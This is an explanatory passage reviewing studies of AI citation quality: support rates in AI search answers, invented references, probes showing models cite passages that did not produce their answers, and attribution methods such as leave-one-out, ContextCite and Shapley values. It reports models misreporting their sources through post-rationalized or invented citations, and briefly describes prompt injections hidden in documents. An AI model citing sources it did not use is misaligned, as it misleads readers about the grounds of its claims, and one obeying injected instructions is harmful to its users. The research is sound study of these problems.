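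In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) got a much better result for the same product. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport, and collected 7,583 Overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, assign each claim one of five labels. It labelled 84.6% of claims as directly supported and 4.4% as more loosely supported, or 89% in total. It labelled another 7% as not covered by the sources, 2.7% as contradicted by them, and 1.4% as claims on which the sources conflicted.

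A third test falls in between. Oumi, which makes HallOumi, used an improved version of it on more than 4,000 difficult factual questions and reported that the cited sources supported 67% of claims in early 2026.

Apart from the questions, these tests differ most in what the judge was allowed to read. Xu and colleagues gave their judge the full text of every page the Overview cited, typically eight, and support from any of them was enough. In the health audit, HallOumi checked each statement against only the pages attached to it. In Oumi's own test, the judge saw only the text fragments that Google's links pointed to. The 89% therefore measures how often a claim has support somewhere in the list of sources. The link beside a given sentence probably supports it less often.

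Scores per claim also look better than scores per answer. Only 41.9% of the Overviews in Xu and colleagues' study had support for every claim, according to their university (WashU, 2026). The average Overview contained about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only about 22% of Overviews of that length would be fully supported. The actual share is higher, seemingly because unsupported claims cluster in some Overviews, and probably also because short Overviews have fewer claims that could fail.

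Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations, did worse in a test by Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC. They gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts beside the link. With GPT-5.4, 100.0% of links opened and 93.7% of pages were on topic, but only 47.7% supported the facts. Across the stronger models, that last figure ranged from 39% to 77%. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the statement.

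The researchers also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. They suggest that too much retrieved text overwhelms the models. That may be right, but their scoring could also contribute, because it compares each statement with one source at a time. A growth rate calculated from figures in two sources would fail against each, though ALCE would pass it. A report based on many searches may well contain more such statements.

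Audits of older systems in 2025 had similar results. SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues' automated check of medical answers, found that sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses from seven models, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. *DeepTRACE*, from Salesforce AI Research, scored AI search tools on eight measures. Particle.news' *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims* reports that the rate of unsupported claims ranged from about 23% for Bing Chat to 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research agent. It adds that some experts and vendors wanted stronger validation of the language model that did the scoring. Citation accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80%, according to Earth.com's *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*.

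These figures don't measure how often the answers were true. Oumi found the right answer in about 91% of Overviews, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy improved when Google changed from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. In the health audit, support had almost no correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.01), and Overviews with no citations scored about as well on the physicians' rules as those with them. One possible reason is that the model answered from its weights, but confirming this would take a different kind of test.

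So a working, supportive citation is weak evidence that the rest of an answer is correct.

### Invented references

When a model writes a reference from parametric memory, it may combine a real author in the right field with a title that author could plausibly have written, for a paper that doesn't exist. Walters and Wilder found many such combinations when they checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that they found 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's to be invented.

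Later models didn't all improve on that. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of 13 models with rates between 14% and 95%. Such rates are hard to compare because studies may count different faults. Some references are entirely invented, while others name a real paper but list the wrong authors, year or journal. A reader can usually still find the paper if the reference has the wrong year.

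Invented references have also reached the scientific literature. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes an investigation in which 60 of 300 sampled submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, contained at least one AI hallucination. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that false references make up a modest share of the references in many papers, rather than filling a few. That makes them harder to catch, since a reviewer who checks three references from a list of fifty will probably find that all three exist. Fields where authors seem to use language models more also had more false references (a correlation of 0.44), which is consistent with language models being the cause but doesn't prove it.

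Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems cited. Between 5% and 18% didn't open. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented, rather than taken offline, if the archive had no copy. By that rule, 3% to 13% of all addresses were invented.

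Systems with similar rates of dead links could differ in how many of those links had ever worked. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1% dead links, but about two thirds of those had once existed, which suggests that the agent had retrieved them from an out-of-date index. For four OpenAI models with search, no dead link had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links conservative, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved is counted as invented.

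Dead links are easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own citations, and dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. But the experiment measured only whether links opened, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that supports the statement no better.

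### What can go wrong behind a working link

A cited source may not support everything in a statement. One Overview in the study by Xu and colleagues described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. In the health audit, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages. Errors like these are easy to miss because the cited page covers nearly everything else in the sentence.

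A source can also support a statement and be wrong. Studies disagree on whether AI Overviews choose good sources. Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did slightly worse than the top five ordinary search results on four of six credibility criteria, partly because AI Overviews favoured commercial health sites over government and academic ones. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with an average credibility score of 0.73 for cited sites and 0.61 for ordinary results. The first study scored individual health pages and the second scored whole websites on mostly non-medical topics, so both may be right.

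Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims, so better sources alone would not stop a system from misreporting them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that no current benchmark follows the whole chain from a claim through its citation and source passage to the reliability of the source.

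Cited pages can also change. A forecast or a list of school closures may have supported an Overview in the morning and contradicted it by the time the researchers saved the page. The WashU researchers give this as one reason to treat the 11% of unsupported claims as an upper limit. Another is that they couldn't collect posts from social platforms, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for about one citation in eight. A later reader also can't tell whether a changed page supported the statement without a dated copy of the version the system used.

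Finally, judges make mistakes, and not all in the same direction. HallOumi rejected statements that people accepted. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of machine-written literature surveys, agreed with people on 20 of 24 citations and was more lenient in all four disagreements. Grok agreed with human annotators on 98 of 100 labels, and both its errors were also too lenient. Only 40 of those 100 labels counted as support. If one in twenty of the claims it passed had no support, the 11% would rise by more than four points, so the upper limit is less certain than it seems.

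The definition of support can be loose even when the judge applies it correctly. An Overview stated that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. One source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the ceremony's usual length as about three and a half hours. Xu and colleagues use this as an example of looser support and count it towards their 89%, but a stricter researcher could reasonably call the 2026 time a guess.

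Some claims are never judged because the extraction step misses them. When two annotators compared 100 Overviews with the claims extracted from them, they found 273 missing facts, about one in six. *GANDR* (2026), which checks claims in legal answers, has the same limitation. Its checker caught 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators would have questioned, but the annotators worked from the program's list of claims, so neither they nor the checker could notice any that the program had left out.

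## Whether the cited source led to the statement

A source can support a statement without having led the system to it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a system that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document containing that answer. The sentence and the citation would be the same whether the system took the answer from the document or produced it from its weights and then picked a document that supported it.

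If software looks for sources after the model has finished writing, as in the chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues, the sources can't have influenced the answer. It's harder to tell whether they did when a system places documents in the model's input and has the model cite them as it writes. To find out, researchers have to change the documents or the model's internal computation and see how the answer differs.

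### A definition and two conditions

Let *A* be the set of documents that a system retrieved, *s* a statement it wrote, and *a* the document it cites for *s*. Wallat and colleagues call the citation faithful if

- *a* is in *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* causally affected *s*.

Membership of *A* rules out references that the model invented. The audits in the previous section measured support. Most evaluations leave out the causal requirement.

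A cited source did not lead to the statement if the model post-rationalized, meaning that it looked for a source when it already had its answer. Such a model may choose a document only by matching words. The document may support the answer, such as a page saying that Berlin is the capital of Germany, or be useless, such as a page about Berlin's nightlife.

Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is abstract and that no single test settles whether a citation meets it. They propose two conditions that any faithful citation should satisfy:

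1. If somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or arrive at the old one differently, by using another document or its memory.
2. If somebody adds irrelevant documents to the input and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same too.

In the revenue example, suppose a researcher edits document A so that 2025 revenue is 528 million instead of 540 million. A model that relies on A should now answer 10%, because (528 − 480) / 480 = 48 / 480 = 0.10. If it still writes 12.5%, the edited document did not lead it to that answer. This doesn't prove that the original document didn't lead to the original answer, because the model may have relied on A before the edit and then, given an odd figure, fallen back on a news story from its training data. The condition allows for this. Wallat and colleagues thought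 that testing the condition properly would require understanding the model's internal process better than current techniques allow, so they tested the condition about irrelevant documents instead.

### The planting probe

Their subject was Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. It answered 1,444 real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages in its input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the longer published version, give an example that shows how the probe works:

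1. The model answers a question and cites its sources. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites documents 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy "Carl Weathers" onto the end of a document that the model did not cite for this statement. Here they used a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again, with the doctored document in its input.
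4. If the old statement recurs, the researchers check whether the model now cites the doctored document for it.

In this case it did. The new answer cited documents 1 and 2 and the Nixon speech, which did not mention *Rocky* and now ended mid-sentence with an actor's name.

The researchers planted words in three kinds of document, and the kind made a large difference.

| Where they planted the words | Trials | Old statement recurred | Doctored document cited for it | Share of recurrences |
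|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The abstract reports the highest of these figures as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", and others have repeated it in that form. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives it as a rate for citations in current RAG systems generally, although it comes from one model.

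The 57% is a share of the trials in which researchers had planted Command R+'s own words in a relevant document and the old statement recurred. Over all 702 trials, the share is 39%. Both figures exclude the citations that the model produced before the tampering, so neither is a share of the citations it gives in ordinary use.

A misplaced citation in this probe exposes a way of choosing citations that can go wrong, but it can't show that the answer came from memory. Suppose Command R+ did learn from document 1 that Weathers played Creed, and then chose its citations by searching the documents for his name. Its original citation of document 1 would meet the definition, because the document supported the answer and led to it, but the planted name would still cause the model to misplace a citation.

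### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. Editing a model's input can change its citations for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words, so they ran each trial with and without those words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

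They also scored every trial, whether or not the old wording recurred. Even with nothing planted, the copied words recurred in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them the first time, so their recurrence does not show that the planting had any effect.

The control rate is how often a model cites a passage without the planted words. For a passage that the system retrieved but the original answer did not cite, this rate must be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, which always chose the most likely next token, repeats its original answer. The researchers had to measure the rate for unrelated passages taken from other questions. The models cited these in 17 of 7,625 trials, or 0.2%.

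The control made the greatest difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. After planting, Qwen cited these passages in 79% to 90% of trials, counting a citation anywhere in the answer. The control rate was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the original answer cited. The attributable rate was therefore negative on all four datasets, between −10 and −21 percentage points. Without the control, the high citation rates could be mistaken for widespread post-rationalization.

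This doesn't refute the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of document, because they counted only citations attached to the copied statement. Khan and Bhuyan also found an effect, of 11 to 20 points, when they used this stricter count. Only one of their datasets had enough questions of this type for a reliable estimate, which was 10.6 points.

Their main measure was the one for retrieved but uncited passages:

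| Dataset | Trials | Citation moved to the doctored passage | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 371 | 52 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 29 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 64 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 25 | 2.9% |

Nobody knows why the rate on RAGTruth is so much lower. Its passages are web text and its answers are longer, but four datasets are too few to separate the effects of these two differences. A rate from one dataset shouldn't be used to describe a model.

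Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful". This again overstates the results, because the rate is for doctored inputs. The rate across the three Wikipedia datasets is also closer to one in eight (145 of 1,123).

These rates are far below 57%, and the model and the scoring both differ. The citation format probably also matters. Command R+ could add the Nixon speech to its list and keep documents 1 and 2, but Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage could be cited only in place of the genuine one. In one trial, Qwen correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the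 article about Ledger was still in its input.

The researchers also tested whether training a model to give correct answers improves its citations. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had trained them from the same Qwen model with rewards for matching a reference answer. On NQ, none did much better than the original model. Their attributable rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for Qwen, though R-Search had higher rates than Qwen on all four datasets, and its difference on RAGTruth, 5.9% against 2.9%, was statistically significant. It isn't surprising that this training did not reliably improve citations, since the rewards don't depend on which passage the agent cites.

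The experiment has limits, however. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. The researchers would probably have noticed if training had halved the rate on NQ, but they could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 11%. They also switched off the agents' own searching and gave them five fixed passages, in a format unlike the one they had trained on. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for Qwen. The experiment did not test how the agents cite pages they have found themselves.

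### Do planted words amount to support?

A sceptic could object that the probe is unfair, because adding "Carl Weathers" to a passage about the cast of *Rocky* does give some hint of who played Apollo Creed. Khan and Bhuyan raise a version of this objection. They told the model to answer from the passages, and the doctored passage contains the words of the answer, so citing it could count as following instructions. They suggest checking a sample of cases by hand but haven't done so.

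Wallat and colleagues tested the objection in the published version of their study. They took the trials in which Command R+ had cited a doctored document and gave the model that document alone. If the document contained the claim, the model should have been able to reproduce the statement from it. It did so in only 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of document, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given the sources it had originally cited. The researchers conclude that most of the doctored documents did not contain the claim.

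That is probably right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The model failed to reproduce the statement more often than not even from the original sources, so a failure is weak evidence that a document lacks the claim. For the relevant but uncited documents, the model reproduced the statement in 57 of 273 cases from the doctored document and in 111 from its original sources. Discarding those 57 cases lowers the headline rate from 57% to 45% (216 of 476). A harsher correction is to assume that a doctored document with real support would succeed only as often as the original sources did. About half of the 273 would then have had some support (57 / 111 is 0.51), and the rate would fall to about 28%. This is too harsh, because the model may have produced some of the 57 from memory, but even 28% is substantial.

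The random documents are better evidence. Even on a generous reading, an actor's name at the end of a Nixon speech doesn't support any statement about *Rocky*, yet the model cited such documents 12% of the time. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages from unrelated questions, the attributable rates were 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1% on the four datasets in the table. So planted words alone do lead to some citations. The objection is stronger against the 57%, because there the planted words and the subject of the document may together have resembled support.

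### Changing the facts in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other condition, altered information. They had a model answer a question from five passages, picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and replaced it throughout the passages with a false one. They then asked the question again and counted the new answer as coming from the passages if it contained the false number, or from memory if it repeated the original.

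Most answers followed the passages, sometimes even when the passages were obviously wrong. For example, a model dated the first iPhone to 1967 when the passages did. The share of scored answers that came from memory instead ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. Within the Qwen family, the share rose to 13.3% for a model with 14 billion parameters, about twice as many as the Llama model has. Among the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same as for the other answers. One model dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 and cited two passages for it, although the researchers had changed the date in the passages to 1866.

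The models resisted stranger edits more often. The rate of resistance for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 4.6% when dates were changed by two to five years to 16.3% when they were changed by 120 to 200 years. For the model with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 8.5% to 17.6%. Ignoring an impossible date is sensible, so Abbas and colleagues suggest reading the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. In about a quarter of its trials, the larger Qwen model gave both the edited number and the one from its memory and objected to the source. For example, it reported that *Jersey Shore* ended in 2029 and added that this could be a mistake in the information provided. Abbas and colleagues counted such answers as coming from the passages.

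The researchers' first results were about twice as high because they had edited the text of the passages but not the titles. For example, the year in a passage about the 2016 Summer Olympics might be changed to 2029 while the title still contained 2016. A model that took "2016" from the title had used the passage, but the researchers had counted its answer as coming from memory. After they edited the titles too, the measured rate of answers from memory fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

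This test can't establish that a particular citation is faithful either. It changes the number in every passage at once, so it shows only that an answer depended on the retrieved text as a whole. If two reports gave the same revenue and the model took the figure from one but cited the other, the model would still pass. The two kinds of test give compatible results, though. On short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model used in both studies took most of its answers from the passages, but a few copied words could lead it to cite the wrong passage.

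Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify answers the model gave from memory, using entailment classifiers like those ALCE uses to score support. The classifiers did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model citing passages that agree with what it remembers, which a check of support would not flag. That may well happen in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage, and a classifier that noticed a changed date should have rejected the citation. It seems more likely that the classifiers missed the altered numbers.

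### Inside one model

Experiments on inputs and outputs don't show how a model chooses to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) investigates this inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a technique called activation patching. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. Patching means copying some activations from one run of the model into another and observing what changes.

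The researchers ran each question twice. One run had a relevant document in the input, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The other had a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The instructions told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. What the model does straight after the answer, "Kampala", shows which it has chosen, because an opening bracket begins a citation and a full stop ends the sentence. The researchers took the model's raw score for the bracket and subtracted its raw score for the full stop. Call the result *D*. They then copied activations at one location from one run into the other, left everything else alone, and measured *D* again:

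score = (*D* patched − *D* distractor) / (*D* relevant − *D* distractor)

Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the distractor. If copying one set of activations from the relevant run into the distractor run raises *D* to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so copying those activations alone restores half of the difference. A score of 0 would mean copying them restores none of it.

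No single component controlled citing. Damaging one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the effect, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Citing apparently requires several signals at once, so it is easier to disrupt than to start.

One of those signals comes from matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carry the result to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is worded identically in both runs, but copying the activations at that one word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Those activations seem to record that the document has already mentioned Uganda. Van Dort and Heuss call this a shallow heuristic. Roughly, the model tends to cite a document that names the subject of the question.

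The model's internal representation of the answer, at the word "Kampala", was not among the most decisive causes of the citation. The researchers had expected it to be one of the main causes, as it should be if the model cites a document because it took the answer from there. They infer that the citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

A further experiment gives this some support. When the researchers amplified the components involved in citing by a factor of 1.2, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers stayed about as accurate as before.

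However, the case for two separate processes is not conclusive. Van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model arrives at its answers, so they can't say how much of that mechanism is also involved in citing. They also report that late signals gather at the answer's position and that a citation depends on the answer being correct. The distractors are another weakness, because they concerned a different subject and so lacked both the name and the fact. A sentence such as "Entebbe is a city in Uganda" would show whether the name alone is enough.

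All these results come from one small model answering short factual questions, mostly with a single document. On questions that need several documents, the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time, and 2.4% after amplification, so the study provides little evidence about longer answers. In the planting probe, planted words drew more citations in a relevant passage than in a random one, with both Command R+ and Qwen. Name matching would help explain this result, because a relevant passage usually names the subject of the question already.

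### When the citation is correct anyway

If a source supports a statement, whether it led to the statement often doesn't matter to a reader who opens the source. Somebody who opens document A and does the division has her own grounds for believing the 12.5%, however the system arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage lacks confirmatory power if it agrees with a claim but did not produce it. That seems too strong. The company wrote its annual report without the model's help, so the report is an equally good check on the figure whether or not the model used it.

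The reader can still be misled when the sources conflict. Suppose the system retrieves five documents. Four give the 2024 revenue as a restated 500 million, which makes growth 8%, and only the fifth, document A, still has the old figure. A model that starts from a remembered growth rate of 12.5% and looks for a document that supports it will cite A. The reader opens A, finds that it supports the statement, and sees no sign of the other four.

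Khan and Bhuyan's example sounds worse, but it is an incorrect citation that the ordinary test from the previous section catches. They describe a careful reader who opens the cited passage, finds the words of the claim and is reassured, though the answer came from elsewhere. But the passage in their example is the Batman plot summary with four stray words at the end, and anyone who reads it for support will reject it.

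Ding and colleagues' experiment suggests that most readers don't open the source. They may rely on its reputation instead. Wallat and colleagues want people to be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, which only makes sense if the answer came from them. If a citation happens to be correct, a reader who relies on reputation still ends up with a well-supported belief, but later answers could mislead her. For example, she sees citations to company reports and concludes that the system reads them, when it may be repeating old figures that the reports happen to confirm.

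She would find out when a report contained something new. The experiment with altered dates imitates that situation. When the changes were small and believable, the two Qwen models kept to the old date in 4.6% and 8.5% of trials, even though the passages they could cite now contradicted it.

Following the source isn't always better for the reader, though. The answer that dated the iPhone to 1967 followed its passages and was false. If a retrieved page contains an error, a reader who won't open the page is safer with a model that doesn't repeat the error, and safest with one that reports the conflict, as the larger Qwen model did for *Jersey Shore*.

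Wallat and colleagues propose that when a system answers from memory, it should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Readers could then see which statements did not come from a document. This requires identifying those statements. Abbas and colleagues built a detector for this, but even among the answers it ranked as most suspicious, at most 45% had come from memory, so labeling those answers "model memory" would be wrong more than half the time.

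The operator of a system may have the most practical reason to care whether the cited source led to the statement. If someone deletes document A because it contains a mistake, the answers that depended on A should change. An answer that came from the model's memory will probably stay the same, but cite another document.

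## Tracing a statement to the text it depended on

A few planted words made Command R+ cite a speech by Richard Nixon for a fact about *Rocky*. Because models can cite the wrong source, researchers have developed ways to calculate what an answer depended on without asking the model. Context attribution scores text in the model's input by how much the answer depended on it, while training-data attribution is used to find the source in the model's training data.

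These methods look for the text that caused a statement, whether or not that text supports it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that this is useful when a model has misread something. In the revenue example, the model misread 480 million as 450 million, so a check of support would find no text supporting its 20% figure. A causal method should point to the sentence containing 480 million, which is the one a reviewer needs to check.

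### Deleting one part at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. Software deletes one source from the input, computes how probable the original answer now is, puts the source back and moves on to the next. The score of source *i* for an answer *R* is

score(i) = p(R | all sources) − p(R | all sources except i)

To calculate the probability of the original answer, the software feeds that answer back to the model instead of generating a new one, reads off the probability of each token and multiplies them. Researchers usually add the logarithms instead, because the product for a long answer is tiny. Someone who sees only the finished text can't do this calculation.

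A source can be a document, a sentence or a single word. Testing smaller pieces locates the cause more precisely but takes more computation, since each piece needs its own run of the model. Five documents take five extra runs, while the sentences of a long article may take a hundred.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

ContextCite gets by with fewer runs by deleting many sources at once:

1. For each source, the software flips a coin and deletes the source if it comes up tails.
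2. It computes the probability of the original answer, given whatever is left.
3. It repeats this with new coin flips, often 32 times in all.
4. It converts each probability *p* to log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and finds the weights that best predict them:

log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present in a run and 0 otherwise. The weight *w*ᵢ is the source's score. The method uses log odds because a sum of weights can exceed 1, which a probability can't.

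In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 runs to attribute an answer about the weather in Antarctica to a context of 98 sentences. Ordinarily 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, so they assumed that most weights are zero and fitted them with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. The assumption seems reasonable for the summaries and answers they examined, because only a few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted.

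They also used the scores to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to take control of the answer. The hidden instruction had the highest score in more than 95% of tests. Prompt injections are a favourable case for this method because they change the answer drastically and nothing else in the input would have produced that answer.

### Cheaper scores

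Thirty-two extra runs per statement is a lot of computation for a product with millions of users. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes several ways to speed up leave-one-out, such as running the deletions on a smaller model, though the smaller model's scores only approximate the original's.

Another shortcut uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. As the model writes each token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information each head takes from each token. Averaging the weights over all heads came close to matching ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

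Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that some heads are much more informative than others. When Phi-3.5-mini reported that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, one head concentrated on the distances of his kicks and others on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

score(i) = Σ θ_h · (attention that head h pays to source i)

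AT2 learns the coefficients θ from random deletions on 2,000 training examples. It can then score a new answer in less than half the time of a single run of the model, about as accurately as methods that need at least 32 runs. The training takes about 64,000 runs, so AT2 uses less total computation than a method with 32 runs per statement only after about 2,000 statements. It requires access to the model's internals, and an operator has to repeat the training for each model.

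*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image. The method learns only from examples in which the model's final answer was correct, so it may be less reliable on wrong answers, which a reviewer has most reason to investigate.

None of these shortcuts guarantees accurate scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves an error guarantee for a method that estimates every leave-one-out score at once. For a permitted error ε, the number of model calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε and doesn't depend on the number of sources. The proof assumes that the answer's probability changes smoothly as the software gradually fades sources out. Liaw and colleagues have tested the method only on a one-billion-parameter model with twelve short passages, and they acknowledge that deleting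 the passages one at a time might have been faster in that test.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley (which works from the model's internal states) and *TracLLM* (2025), which searches long inputs for the texts behind an output. One of the paper's measures, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between a method's predicted effects of random deletions and their actual effects, so a perfect score is 1.

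They also measured whether each method found the passages that helped the model answer correctly, using multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with six passages each. They either kept only the three highest-scoring passages or removed those three, then recorded how much of the accuracy gain from all six remained.

| Method | Prediction of random deletions (range over nine tests) | Benefit kept with the top three passages alone | Benefit lost without them |
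|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.77 to 0.97 | 78% | 19% |
| AttriBoT | 0.75 to 0.94 | 78% | 24% |
| TracLLM | 0.64 to 0.82 | 100% | 44% |
| TokenShapley | 0.11 to 0.56 | 84% | 24% |

The last two columns are for Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions best, but it has an advantage there because it fits its weights to random deletions. TracLLM was better at finding passages that the model could answer from.

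In TracLLM's results, three passages were enough to provide the whole benefit, yet removing them eliminated less than half of it. Presumably the other three passages contained much of the same information.

### When two documents contain the same figures

Suppose a system retrieves an annual report, A, and a press release, B, that repeats its revenue figures. The answer "Revenue grew 12.5%" has probability 0.9 if the context contains A, B or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because B still supplies the figures when A is removed. B scores 0 for the same reason.

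The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by averaging over orders. Start with no documents, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in probability when it arrives. If A comes first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 and gets 0.7, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, it gets the 0.7. Each document's average is (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. For *n* documents in general, with *v*(*S*) as the answer's probability given a set *S* of them, document *i* gets

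φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

The two zeros correctly show that deleting either document alone would not change the answer, which an operator wants to know before removing a press release from a database. A reviewer would be wrong to conclude that the answer didn't depend on the documents, because deleting both lowers its probability to 0.2.

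The two values of 0.35 add up to 0.7, the documents' total effect, and Shapley values always add up in this way. But the equal split comes from a rule that interchangeable documents get equal credit. It isn't evidence that the model used both. The model may have read only A and turned to B in the runs where A was missing, and all four probabilities would be the same. A value of 0.35 doesn't even show that the documents repeat each other. Suppose instead that document C contains only the 2024 revenue and document D only the 2025 revenue, so that the model needs both:

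| | Neither | One alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B repeat each other | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 |
| C and D complete each other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values are identical in both cases, even though removing one document would not affect the answer in the first case and removing either would ruin it in the second. With two documents, it's better to show the reviewer the four probabilities.

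ContextCite also has difficulty with copies, because a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either document is enough. If it were fitted to the four probabilities for A and B without the penalty on large weights, it would predict 0.38 with neither document, 0.79 with one and 0.96 with both. The problem gets worse with more copies. If five documents contain the figures, a random run deletes all five only one time in 32, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 runs does. In that case, the fit has no evidence that the answer depends on the documents.

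Calculating exact Shapley values requires the answer's probability for every possible set of documents or sentences. Ten documents form 1,024 sets, and 98 sentences form about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents, and *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) approximates the values by working with clusters of documents.

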